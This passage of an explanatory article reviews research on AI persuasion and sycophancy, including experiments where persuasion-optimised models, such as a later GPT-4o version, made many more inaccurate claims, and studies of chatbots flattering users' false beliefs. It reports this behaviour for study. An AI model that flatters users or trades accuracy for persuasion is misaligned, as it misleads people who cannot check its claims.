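The researchers used another AI model to check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to professional fact-checkers'. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But when GPT-4o's March 2025 version was told to use facts, that share fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

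Changes to the models themselves had mixed effects.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Using a reward model to pick the most persuasive reply (Llama 3.1) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama 3.1) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Using GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
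| Telling the model to invent facts (Llama 3.1) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average system in their experiments. It would also make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation (29.7% of 22.1 claims), compared with about one for the average system (16% of 5.6 claims).

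The false claims don't appear to have persuaded people. Telling a model to invent facts made it less accurate without making it more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. A more likely explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model pushed to produce 25 factual claims in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

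Accurate information can also persuade, and a chatbot's persuasiveness can do people good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a listener who can't check 25 claims can't tell whether a conversation is correcting a mistake or creating one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could be more persuasive than human experts in text conversations.

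Hackenburg and colleagues instructed every model in their experiments to persuade, whereas an ordinary chatbot has no such instruction. Their comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most relevant to everyday use. OpenAI presumably didn't aim to make the later version better at changing political opinions, yet when instructed to persuade, it was more persuasive and much less accurate than the earlier one.

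### Is the conflict built in?

Pleasing users sometimes conflicts with being candid. If a user believes something false and wants to hear that it is true, an accurate answer will be unwelcome. A developer that wants a candid chatbot has to accept that users will rate some of its best answers badly. Even then, the accurate answer may conflict only with what the user wants at that moment. For example, someone who hopes that two drugs are safe to take together also wants to avoid being harmed by them.

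The rest seems to depend mainly on what developers reward. Some errors are unavoidable when a model first learns from text, because some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A later stage of training can teach it to say that it doesn't know instead, and the 2026 experiment showed that current methods can remove many wrong answers, though they also remove some right ones.

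Sycophancy also responds to training. OpenAI removed the worst of it in about a day by reverting to an earlier model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a change to training that stops agreement from increasing while otherwise altering the resulting model as little as possible. Models can also become more accurate without becoming less persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues' models did when trained on persuasive conversations.

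Whether developers reward candour depends partly on commercial incentives. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem, because people trust an agreeable chatbot more and are more willing to use it again. They want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. OpenAI's quick reversal is some evidence against their view of the market, but users can object only to flattery they notice, and participants in the experiments often called the agreeable AI fair or objective.

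Customers who bear the consequences of a chatbot's mistakes have better reasons to choose a candid one. A hospital or law firm can compare a chatbot's answers with what later turned out to be true, which someone asking about a quarrel with a friend usually can't. Warren and colleagues found that ordinary users also say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. But a company that trains on thumbs-up ratings learns how people react to a particular answer, which can differ from what they say they want in general.

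After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch. It is harder to say how much the newest chatbots have improved, because Cheng and colleagues' results, published in March 2026, cover models tested between March and August 2025, the most recent of which was GPT-5. Ibrahim and colleagues' method would give a simple measure for newer models. A developer could ask a model the same factual questions with and without a user's wrong opinion attached, and publish how many more it got wrong when the opinion was included.
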